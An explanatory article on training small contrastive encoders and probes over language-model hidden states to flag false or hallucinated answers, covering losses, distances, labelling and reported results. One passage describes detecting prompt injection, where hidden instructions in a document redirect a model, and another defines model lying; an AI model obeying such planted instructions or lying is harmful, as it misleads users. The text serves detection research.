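# Contrastive training of encoders that separate true from false language-model answers

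## How a small network can read a language model's hidden states

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give wrong answers that read as fluently as their right ones. Contrastive training of encoders is one way to catch such answers. A researcher feeds questions and answers to the model, records numbers the model computes as it processes each pair, and trains a second, far smaller network on those numbers. This small network, the encoder, turns each recording into a point in a new space. Training pulls the points of true answers together and pushes the points of false answers away from them. A new answer is suspect if its point lands among those of the false answers.

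The method requires access to the model's internals. Other detectors don't. Some ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, and others look at the probability the model gave to its own words. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) note in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that repeated sampling often takes a lot of computation, and that a low probability can come from unusual phrasing as well as from uncertainty about the content. Getting the internal numbers takes little computation by comparison, since the model produces them anyway.

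### One vector per token per layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Current models mostly use a design called the transformer. It starts by looking up a list of numbers, a vector, for every token, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to each vector. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each vector by itself. For the token at position $t$,

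$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + f_{\ell,t}$$

where $a$ and $f$ are the contributions of the two blocks at layer $\ell$. The result, $h_{\ell,t}$, is the hidden state of that token at that layer. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large matrix, gets one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

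Attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the hidden states for "Hartford" can include information about "Connecticut", but not the reverse. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so even a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers.

### From many vectors to one

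Most detectors take a single vector per answer, so the researcher has to choose a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last token, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. The alternative is to average over all tokens (mean pooling). *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which averaging did worse, since the hidden states of early tokens are computed without access to later ones. However, the last token may come after the model has drifted into repetition or side remarks. Wang and colleagues got better detection from the last token of the first sentence.

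A classifier's accuracy depends on which token's hidden state it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers at different tokens of answers that Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model, gave to trivia questions. On a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, classifiers scored 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford". Finding that token is an extra step, for which they used a second language model. Classifiers scored 0.76 even at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. This suggests that a detector probably relies partly on whether the model can answer the question, and not only on whether the particular answer is true.

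A detector can also learn how to pool hidden states across tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a trained vector scores every token and the detector classifies the average of the hidden states, weighted by those scores.

Wang and colleagues consistently found the best layer between the first and the last, but its exact position varied with the model and the dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on three sets of questions. The median best layer for reading a finished answer was 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. It is less clear why detection tends to weaken towards the end. *DRIFT* (2026), which reports a peak near layer 20 of 28 in an earlier Qwen model, suggests that the final layers discard information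 that isn't needed to choose the next token. Nobody can confidently predict the right layer, so researchers usually try several and keep the best. They have to choose it using data kept apart from the final test, because the best of 32 attempts will look good partly by luck.

### Probes and encoders

None of this changes the language model. Its weights, the numbers it learned in its own training, stay frozen, and all the new learning happens in the small network on top. The simplest such network is a linear probe:

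$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the sum to a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels "true" and "false" as closely as possible. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 learned values, compared with about seven billion in the language model.

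Linguists and computer scientists used probes to look for grammar in language models before anyone used them to look for truth. Belinkov (2021) reviewed that work in *Probing Classifiers* and concluded that a successful probe indicates that the hidden states carry information correlated with a property, but doesn't establish whether the model uses that information when it produces text. A flexible enough probe may also memorise patterns in its training examples.

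An encoder $g$ maps a hidden state $h$ to a new, usually shorter vector, $z = g(h)$. Training aims to place the vectors of true answers close together and far from those of false answers. No single number in $z$ stands for "true", so classifying an answer takes an extra step, such as checking whether its $z$ is closer to the average for true answers or the average for false ones.

The training objective distinguishes a probe from an encoder, and the shape of the network can mislead. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a layer by using the last token's hidden states from all of them. The network shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers, and a small transformer combines them into one vector. This looks much like an encoder, but it is a probe because a linear classifier reads the combined vector and training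 rewards only the correct label. True answers have to fall on the right side of a boundary, but they don't have to lie close together.

### False answers, hallucinations and lies

A false answer disagrees with the facts. "Hallucination" is a vaguer term. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for it, and they apply it to every kind of error. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, in which a model hallucinates when its output conflicts with its training data or with the text in front of it. Suppose a model's training data stopped in September 2023, and in late 2024 someone asks it where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but the answer matches its training data and so isn't a hallucination in their sense. Most work on hidden states uses the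 word more loosely, for any fluent answer that is false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example, in which an open model was asked three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it. It defines a language model's "belief" as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. The three birthdays are not lies by this definition, because the model had no consistent answer to contradict.

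An outdated fact, a wild guess and a deliberate deception all get the label "false", so training on these labels does not teach a network to tell them apart.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers get their labelled examples in three ways. The easiest is to write true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took tables of facts and made a true sentence from each row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they replaced the value with one from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. The labels are nearly indisputable, and producing thousands of sentences takes little work.

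Supplied answers are closer to ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave Llama-2 models each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. For example, they paired "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Nothing happens" and with "You grow watermelons in your stomach". They compared the last hidden state of the question with the last hidden state after each answer, and found that the correct answer changed the state more on average. They interpreted this as awareness of hallucination, but the two answers also differ in length and wording, which could explain some of the difference.

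When a dataset uses the model's own answers, they are labeled after the model writes them. Orgad and colleagues let the model respond freely, compared its response with a reference answer, mostly by automatic rules, and left out refusals. These labels are less reliable because automatic rules can make mistakes. Mrykhin and Malykh match trivia answers against an expected string, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it uses other words. The dataset is also specific to one model, since another model will get different questions wrong.

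A deployed detector has to judge what the model has just written, so its accuracy on the model's own answers matters most in practice. The model's wrong answers are ones it was likely enough to produce. A wrong answer written by a person may be one the model would never have given, and a detector can do well on such answers by picking up that the text is unusual, without detecting that it is false.

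### Scoring a detector

The standard score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. Suppose a detector gives three false answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

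Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, it gets four of the six answers right. Halving all the scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but no score then exceeds 0.5, so the detector flags no answers and accuracy drops to three out of six. AUROC thus measures how well a detector ranks answers, and anyone using the detector still has to find a workable cut-off.

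### The first truth detectors

Azaria and Mitchell published their detector, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), in April 2023. It is a probe with three internal layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its input is the language model's hidden state at a statement's last token. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the tested topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83% with Llama-2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of the five language-model layers tested. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors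 from BERT, an older text model, did no better than this prompting.

The paper's title refers to lying, but the labels record only whether a statement is true or false. The probe was also less accurate on statements the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual statements, which three people checked, and accuracy fell to 60% at the layer that had previously worked best. The AUROC was 0.72, so the probe separated true statements from false ones better than its accuracy suggests, but it labeled about 70% of them true when just under half were. Accuracy rose to 71% at a later layer with a cut-off tuned on some of the new statements.

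In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how hidden states are arranged. They wrote simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", that their Llama-2 models almost certainly understood, and took the hidden state at the closing full stop. When they projected these vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements of a given type separated visibly in the larger models. In those models, a probe based on the mean-difference direction, which is the average hidden state of true statements minus that of false ones, worked about as well as more elaborate probes. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled statements about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

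Marks and Tegmark also addressed part of Belinkov's objection by intervening on the model. Adding the mean-difference direction to the hidden states of a false statement made Llama-2 13B more likely to label it "TRUE". With a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations, the shift was 85% of the gap between false and true statements, compared with 33% for a direction from an ordinary linear probe. Plausibility does not explain everything either. In negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the likely wording is the false one, and probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on such data. Still, Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements, and the sentences they gave their models were mostly written by people.

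One reason to train an encoder to separate answers by distance, rather than to predict a label, is that distances between raw hidden states reflect much besides truth. When Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the last word of a statement instead of at the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. An encoder might learn to ignore topic and wording and place answers close together when they are alike in truth. *LLM Factoscope* (2024), an early attempt, trained a network to compare pairs of internal recordings and reached over 96% accuracy on its own dataset. But what distance means depends on the training. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that contrastive encoders for ordinary text group sentences by similarity, so a falsehood that closely resembles a true answer passes unnoticed. An encoder trained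 on truth labels is trained to separate true answers from false ones, so a clean separation doesn't by itself show how much of the distinction was already in the language model and how much came from the labels and the training.

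## The training objectives and distances, and what they guarantee

Training changes an encoder's weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which is a single number calculated from the vectors the encoder produces. A contrastive loss is high when vectors that belong together are far apart, or when vectors that don't belong together are close. Researchers working on images developed most of these losses for tasks such as recognising faces, and the formulas work just as well with hidden states as input.

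### Three distances

Euclidean distance, $\lVert a-b\rVert$, is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It can disagree with Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but lie 2 units apart. However, many contrastive encoders scale every output to length 1, which puts all the points on the unit sphere. There, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$, so both measures rank pairs from most to least similar in the same order. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.8, and a cosine of 0.1 to 1.8.

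Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector $z$ lies from a class average $\mu$, relative to the spread of the class:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose true answers have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A new answer 2 units from the average along the first axis is one standard deviation away, which is normal for a true answer. An answer 2 units away along the second axis has the same Euclidean distance but is four standard deviations away, which makes it highly suspect.

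The drawback is having to estimate $\Sigma$. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand labelled answers. For an encoder output of 128 numbers, it has 8,256.

### Pairs and margins

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, trained an encoder on pairs of images. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the two outputs and $m$ is the margin, their loss is

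$$L=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 D^2 & \text{for a positive pair}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2 & \text{for a negative pair}\end{cases}$$

This loss pulls a positive pair together at any distance. It pushes a negative pair apart only while the two points are closer than $m$, and the push is strongest when they coincide. Without negative pairs, an encoder could bring the loss to zero by sending every input to the same point.

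The same idea works with cosines. Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics (LSD), a detector that Mir (2025) describes in another paper titled *The Geometry of Truth*, compares the vector for each answer with a reference vector from a separate sentence encoder. With $s_T$ for the cosine of a true example and $s_F$ for that of a false one, the loss for one of each is

$$L=\tfrac12\left[(1-s_T)^2+\max(0,\,s_F+0.3)^2\right]$$

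where 0.3 is the margin. Take a batch with $s_T=0.6$ and $s_F=0.1$. The true example contributes $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$, the false one contributes $(0.1+0.3)^2=0.16$, and the average is 0.16.

To reduce the loss, the true vector has to turn towards its reference, which is 53 degrees away, and the false vector has to turn away from its own reference, now at 84 degrees. (Mir also trains the mapping of the references, so they move too.) If a training step changes the cosines to 0.7 and 0, the loss falls to 0.09. The false example contributes nothing once its cosine is −0.3 or lower, which means an angle of at least about 107 degrees. The true example contributes until its cosine is exactly 1, so the loss is zero only when $s_T=1$ and $s_F\le-0.3$.

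This loss gives true answers a precise target and lets false ones scatter, which seems sensible because there are many ways to be wrong. A researcher who instead applies the loss of Hadsell and colleagues to truth labels has to decide whether two false answers form a positive pair. If they do, training will pull a wrong date and a wrong chemical formula towards the same place, although they may have nothing in common except being false.

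### Triplets and the search for hard examples

A triplet loss compares two distances with each other. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a face-recognition network on an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of someone else:

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \lVert a-p\rVert^2-\lVert a-n\rVert^2+\alpha\right)$$

Here each letter stands for the network's output, and the margin $\alpha$ was 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least $\alpha$ in squared distance. Schroff and colleagues argue that this lets a class spread out, whereas a pairwise loss pulls all its members toward one point. To detect false answers, one could use two true answers as anchor and positive and a false answer as the negative.

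Suppose the squared distance from anchor to positive is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. A negative at 0.9 produces no loss, so the encoder learns nothing from it. A negative at 0.6 is "semi-hard" because it is farther away than the positive but still within the margin, and its loss is 0.1. A negative at 0.4 is hard, with a loss of 0.3. Most random triplets stop producing a loss as training proceeds, so researchers search each batch for those that still do, which is called mining.

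Always choosing the hardest negatives can make an encoder collapse, sending every input to the same point. All distances are then zero, and each triplet has a loss of exactly $\alpha$, or 0.2. That is lower than the 0.3 of the hard triplet above, so an encoder trained only on hard triplets can reduce its loss by collapsing. Schroff and colleagues, who mostly used batches of about 1,800 images, warn that this can happen early in training, and chose semi-hard negatives to avoid it. But *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) cites experiments with batches of 72 in which the hardest negatives gave the best results without collapse.

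Hard-negative mining also amplifies labelling mistakes. A correct answer mislabelled "false" will probably have a hidden state like those of other correct answers, so it will look like an unusually hard negative and mining will select it repeatedly. Schroff and colleagues warn of the same problem with mislabelled and badly photographed faces.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) applied a triplet loss to the hidden states of language models to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read. The anchor came from the model's hidden states after it had read only the user's request. For the positive, the model also read a clean document, and for the negative, a document with a hidden instruction.

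Abdelnabi and colleagues first gave each negative the same request and document as its positive. The loss quickly became very low, but the encoder failed to generalise. It did significantly better when they chose negatives from the whole batch, starting with semi-hard ones and adding hard ones after 3,000 steps. This may be because a matched triplet only requires the poisoned version to be farther from its anchor than the clean version is. It doesn't make distances comparable between requests, which a detector with a single cut-off requires.

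With the best choice of layers, the triplet encoder's AUROC was at least 0.98 on test data that included kinds of attack absent from training. A linear probe did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. The probe used the difference between the hidden states before and after the document, while the encoder received the two states separately and had to learn to compare them.

### The supervised contrastive loss

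A triplet contains one positive and one negative. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each example with everything else in its batch. For an anchor $i$ whose vector $z_i$ has length 1, the loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

$P(i)$ is the set of other examples with the same label, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole batch except the anchor. The fraction is the share of the anchor's total similarity that belongs to the positive $p$. Raising that share means moving the anchor towards $p$ and away from the rest. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the shares.

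For example, suppose a batch has two true answers, at $T_1=(1,0)$ and $T_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and two false ones, at $F_1=(0,1)$ and $F_2=(-1,0)$. $T_2$ is closer to the false answer $F_1$ (cosine 0.8) than to the other true answer (cosine 0.6). With $\tau=1$, the exponentials of its similarities are $e^{0.6}=1.82$ for $T_1$, $e^{0.8}=2.23$ for $F_1$ and $e^{-0.6}=0.55$ for $F_2$. $T_1$'s share of the total is $1.82/4.60$, or about 0.40, so the loss for $T_2$ is $-\ln(1.82/4.60)$, or about 0.93.

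A gradient step on $T_2$'s own loss pulls it towards $T_1$ with a weight of $1-0.40=0.60$ and pushes it away from $F_1$ and $F_2$ with weights equal to their shares, 0.48 and 0.12. These add up to a force of about $(0.72,-0.48)$, to the right and downwards, which swings $T_2$ towards $T_1$. By the same calculation, $F_1$ swings towards $F_2$.

| Anchor | Cosine with same label | Cosines with other label | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
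|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0.6 | 0 and −1 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| T₂ | 0.6 | 0.8 and −0.6 | 0.93 | 2.13 |
| F₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.8 | 1.44 | 8.00 |
| F₂ | 0 | −1 and −0.6 | 0.65 | 0.003 |

At a temperature of 0.1, which Khosla and colleagues used, nearly all of the loss comes from $T_2$ and $F_1$, the two answers that are easiest to confuse. The loss therefore concentrates on hard examples without a separate mining step. If training moves both true answers to $(1,0)$ and both false ones to $(-1,0)$, the loss for each anchor falls to 0.24 at $\tau=1$ and to almost nothing at $\tau=0.1$. It never reaches zero because there is no margin beyond which the loss stops pushing true and false answers apart.

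On images, the supervised contrastive loss seems to tolerate wrong labels better than cross-entropy, the loss that trains ordinary classifiers and probes, although its focus on hard examples might suggest otherwise. Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, shuffled labels with a probability of 30% in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.4% with the supervised contrastive loss, and from 92.8% to 80.7% with cross-entropy.

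Details of the formula can greatly affect accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues averaged over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside, accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, dropped from 78.7% to 67.4%. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) studies another variant, which leaves other examples of the anchor's class out of the denominator so that they no longer compete with the positive.

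The original evidence for the supervised contrastive loss was fairly modest. A network trained with it scored 78.7% on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the same type of network trained with cross-entropy. When Khosla and colleagues reused the two networks on twelve other image datasets, the contrastive one averaged 84.3% and the cross-entropy one 84.7%.

### Two prototypes make a logistic regression

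A prototype loss compares each vector with one representative per class. The prototypes may be learned or may be class averages, or the researcher may fix them before training. With prototypes $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ on the unit sphere, the probability that an answer is true is

$$p(\text{true})=\frac{e^{\,z\cdot\mu_T/\tau}}{e^{\,z\cdot\mu_T/\tau}+e^{\,z\cdot\mu_F/\tau}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_F)\cdot z}{\tau}\right)$$

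and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Training pulls each vector towards its own prototype and pushes it away from the other.

The right-hand side is the formula for a linear probe, or logistic regression, with weights $w=(\mu_T-\mu_F)/\tau$ and no constant term, so the detector uses only the position of $z$ along one direction. The difference between the squared Euclidean distances to the two class averages is also a linear function of $z$, and its direction is the difference between the averages. When $z$ is the hidden state itself, this is the mean-difference direction of Marks and Tegmark. Mahalanobis distance with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by both classes changes the direction to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_F)$, but the boundary stays flat. It curves only if each class has its own covariance matrix.

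A detector that multiplies hidden states by a matrix, scales the result to length 1 and compares it with two prototypes draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. A linear probe could draw the same boundary, though training may orient the detector's boundary differently. *PARALLAX* (2026) also connects the two methods, treating the weights of a logistic probe both as its decision boundary and as the "contrastive direction" for hallucination. An encoder needs a nonlinear network to draw a curved boundary, and whether that helps on new answers has to be tested.

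### The choice of pairs

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. Truth affects training only through the researcher's decision about which examples belong together, and that decision can completely change the result.

Hadsell and colleagues showed this with handwritten 4s and 9s, some of which they had shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. They first treated images with nearly matching pixels as similar, and the encoder sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each position. They then added pairs that linked each image with its shifted copies. The clusters vanished, and digits of similar shape landed close together regardless of their position.

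For answers, the main nuisance is topic. As a rough approximation, suppose a hidden state is a sum of parts:

$$h=u_q\pm v+e$$

Here $u_q$ depends on the question, $v$ is added for true answers and subtracted for false ones, and $e$ covers wording and everything else. For a true and a false answer to the same question, the difference is $2v$ plus the difference in $e$. Because $u_q$ cancels, an encoder can't separate the pair by topic, though a nonlinear encoder could still treat each topic differently. For answers to two different questions, the difference also includes $u_1-u_2$. If most of the false answers in a dataset are about medicine and most of the true ones are about geography, pushing the two groups apart may only teach the encoder to tell medicine from geography.

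It helps to draw positive pairs from different questions, because two true answers to different questions will only end up close together if the encoder suppresses topic. A supervised contrastive loss can combine these with negative pairs from the same question if each batch contains many questions with a true and a false answer to each. Matching true and false answers by question doesn't remove cues in the wording, though. If the false answers tend to be longer, they will tend to be longer within the matched pairs too.

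Matching right and wrong answers to the same question is easy with supplied answers, because someone can write both for every question. A model's own answers are harder to match, because a researcher has to sample several answers to a question and hope to get both kinds. This leaves out every question that the model always gets wrong, and a detector needs to catch those confident errors. Without matching, the encoder may learn to recognise difficult questions instead of false answers, a shortcut that the results of Orgad and colleagues point to.

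### At the optimum, each class becomes one point

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when every class has the same number of examples, the supervised contrastive loss is lowest if all the examples of a class sit at a single point and these points are equally far from one another and balanced around the centre. With two classes, the points lie at opposite ends of the sphere. This arrangement is optimal because all cosines within a class are 1, the highest possible value, and all cosines between the classes are −1, the lowest.

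Graf and colleagues also showed that cross-entropy has the same optimum when it trains an encoder together with a linear classifier, provided that the encoder's outputs can't exceed a fixed length. Both losses are therefore minimized by two tight, opposite clusters. Training proceeds differently under the two losses, however, and in image experiments, networks trained with the contrastive loss came closer to the optimal arrangement.

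The proof requires an encoder that can produce any arrangement of outputs, which *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls "infinitely powerful". The paper also assumes that the outputs lie on the unit sphere and have enough dimensions, a condition easily met with two classes. Real encoders can't always produce every arrangement. For example, many networks end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative coordinates can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so such an encoder can't put true and false answers at opposite points on the sphere.

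The proof holds whatever the labels mean, even if they were assigned by tossing a coin. A plot in which training examples form two compact clusters therefore shows that the optimisation succeeded, but doesn't show whether the labels correspond to anything in the language model. The proof also doesn't cover answers outside the training set, whose positions depend on how the encoder generalises. Graf and colleagues observed that networks closer to the optimum tended to make fewer errors on new images, but they left open whether this holds in general.

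If the loss reaches its minimum, all false answers collapse to the same point, so distance can't distinguish one kind of error from another. Mahalanobis distance also becomes unstable, because it divides by the spread within each class, which shrinks towards zero.

### An encoder cannot add information about truth

Mutual information, written $I(Z;Y)$, measures how much knowing a vector $Z$ reduces uncertainty about a label $Y$. If half the answers are true, a vector can provide at most one bit of information about the label. If hidden states came in only two equally common kinds, with 90% of answers true in one and 10% in the other, knowing the kind would provide about 0.53 bits.

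Since an encoder computes $Z$ from the hidden state $H$ alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(H;Y)$$

Once $H$ is known, $Z$ adds nothing, so $H$ and $Z$ together have the same information about $Y$ as $H$ alone. The two together can't have less than $Z$ alone, so $Z$ can't have more than $H$. In the example, no encoder can get more than 0.53 bits out of the hidden states, or classify more than 90% of new answers correctly on average.

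The inequality applies to a trained encoder used on new answers. It guarantees little on the training set, because training fits the encoder's weights to that set's labels. Real hidden states rarely repeat exactly, so a large enough encoder can memorise which ones came from true answers.

It is also weak evidence about knowledge. A frozen model computes its hidden states from text, so by the same inequality they can't contain more information about truth than the text does. Anyone who knows the facts can tell from the text of a clear factual statement whether it is true. A language model can make that information easier to extract, and an encoder can make it easier still by reshaping the space until a simple distance can separate true from false. If an encoder outperforms a linear probe on new answers, it has made better use of information already in the hidden states.

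One might at least hope that a falling loss means the vectors contain more information about the label. Jeong and Hero show that the supervised contrastive loss doesn't guarantee this. For batches of $N$ examples they derive the bound

$$I\ \ge\ 1+\log N-L_{\text{sup}}-R$$

in which $R$ also depends on the encoder. It is an average ratio that compares a vector's similarity to class averages with its similarity to individual examples. If training reduces $L_{\text{sup}}$ by 0.3 while $R$ rises by 0.4, the guaranteed minimum goes down. This doesn't mean that the information itself goes down, only that the loss can't tell us.

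Jeong and Hero repair the guarantee by adding $R$ to the loss. The gains in accuracy were small, for example from 93.5% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10. Another of their versions compares vectors only with class averages, so $R$ always equals 1 and the bound holds without the extra term. This version is in effect a prototype loss, so with two classes it is the one closest to logistic regression.

### Contrast-consistent search is a different method

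*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a well-known method that needs no truth labels. Despite its name, CCS trains no distances. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, lists it under "contrastive or subspace-based" methods, so it is easy to confuse with the encoders above.

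CCS turns each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's hidden state for each and subtracts the average over all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the final word doesn't give the difference away. A linear probe then assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two statements are true. The loss for a question is

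$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements should be true. With this term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 every time. The second term discourages this by penalizing the lower of the two probabilities. With $p^+=0.8$ and $p^-=0.3$, the loss is $0.01+0.09=0.10$. Answering 0.5 for both statements gives a loss of 0.25, and answering 1 for one and 0 for the other gives a loss of 0. The loss does not pull the hidden states of different questions together or push them apart.

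Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA was the only model whose direct answers became much less accurate with these prompts, falling from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment was more accurate.

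They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy them equally well. For example, a probe could accept the "Yes" statement whenever the question mentions an animal, and the "No" statement whenever it doesn't. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero, even though its output has nothing to do with truth. The paper also reports experiments in which CCS and other unsupervised methods detected prominent features of the text instead of knowledge.

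Better normalisation only partly solves the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. Researchers still build on the method, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

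Training with truth labels rules out the animal probe, because a feature unrelated to the labels would leave a supervised contrastive loss high. The encoder can still learn topic, length or phrasing if these correlate with the labels in the training data.

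## Encoders trained on hidden states and their reported results

Since 2024, researchers have used contrastive encoders to flag wrong answers, change what a model writes, choose examples for a prompt and pick the best of several solutions. Some of these systems don't produce a detection score. Researchers tested the others with different measures on different kinds of answers, so the headline results can't be used to rank them.

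### InternalInspector reads every layer

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I2*, used every layer instead of choosing one. At each layer they recorded the hidden state and the separate contributions of the attention block and the feed-forward block. For Llama-2 7B, this gives three grids of 32 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 400,000 numbers. The grids are laid out like the red, green and blue channels of a colour picture, and the main encoder was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. An eight-layer transformer did about as well.

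They took the hidden states at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer. The encoder therefore has to give the same score to a right answer and a wrong answer if the model produces them on separate attempts at the same question. It can still learn whether the model is likely to get the question right. Orgad and colleagues had found that even simple classifiers can partly predict this before the model writes anything.

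For each anchor, training draws one random positive with the same correctness label and several negatives with the opposite label. Two wrong answers to unrelated questions therefore count as a positive pair. The loss combines a variant of the supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy for a small classifier that turns the encoder's output into a confidence score.

Beigi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of six question sets, covering trivia, school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They labelled the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 60% for SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe. The confidence scores were also closer to actual accuracy, with an average gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with 15 for SAPLMA.

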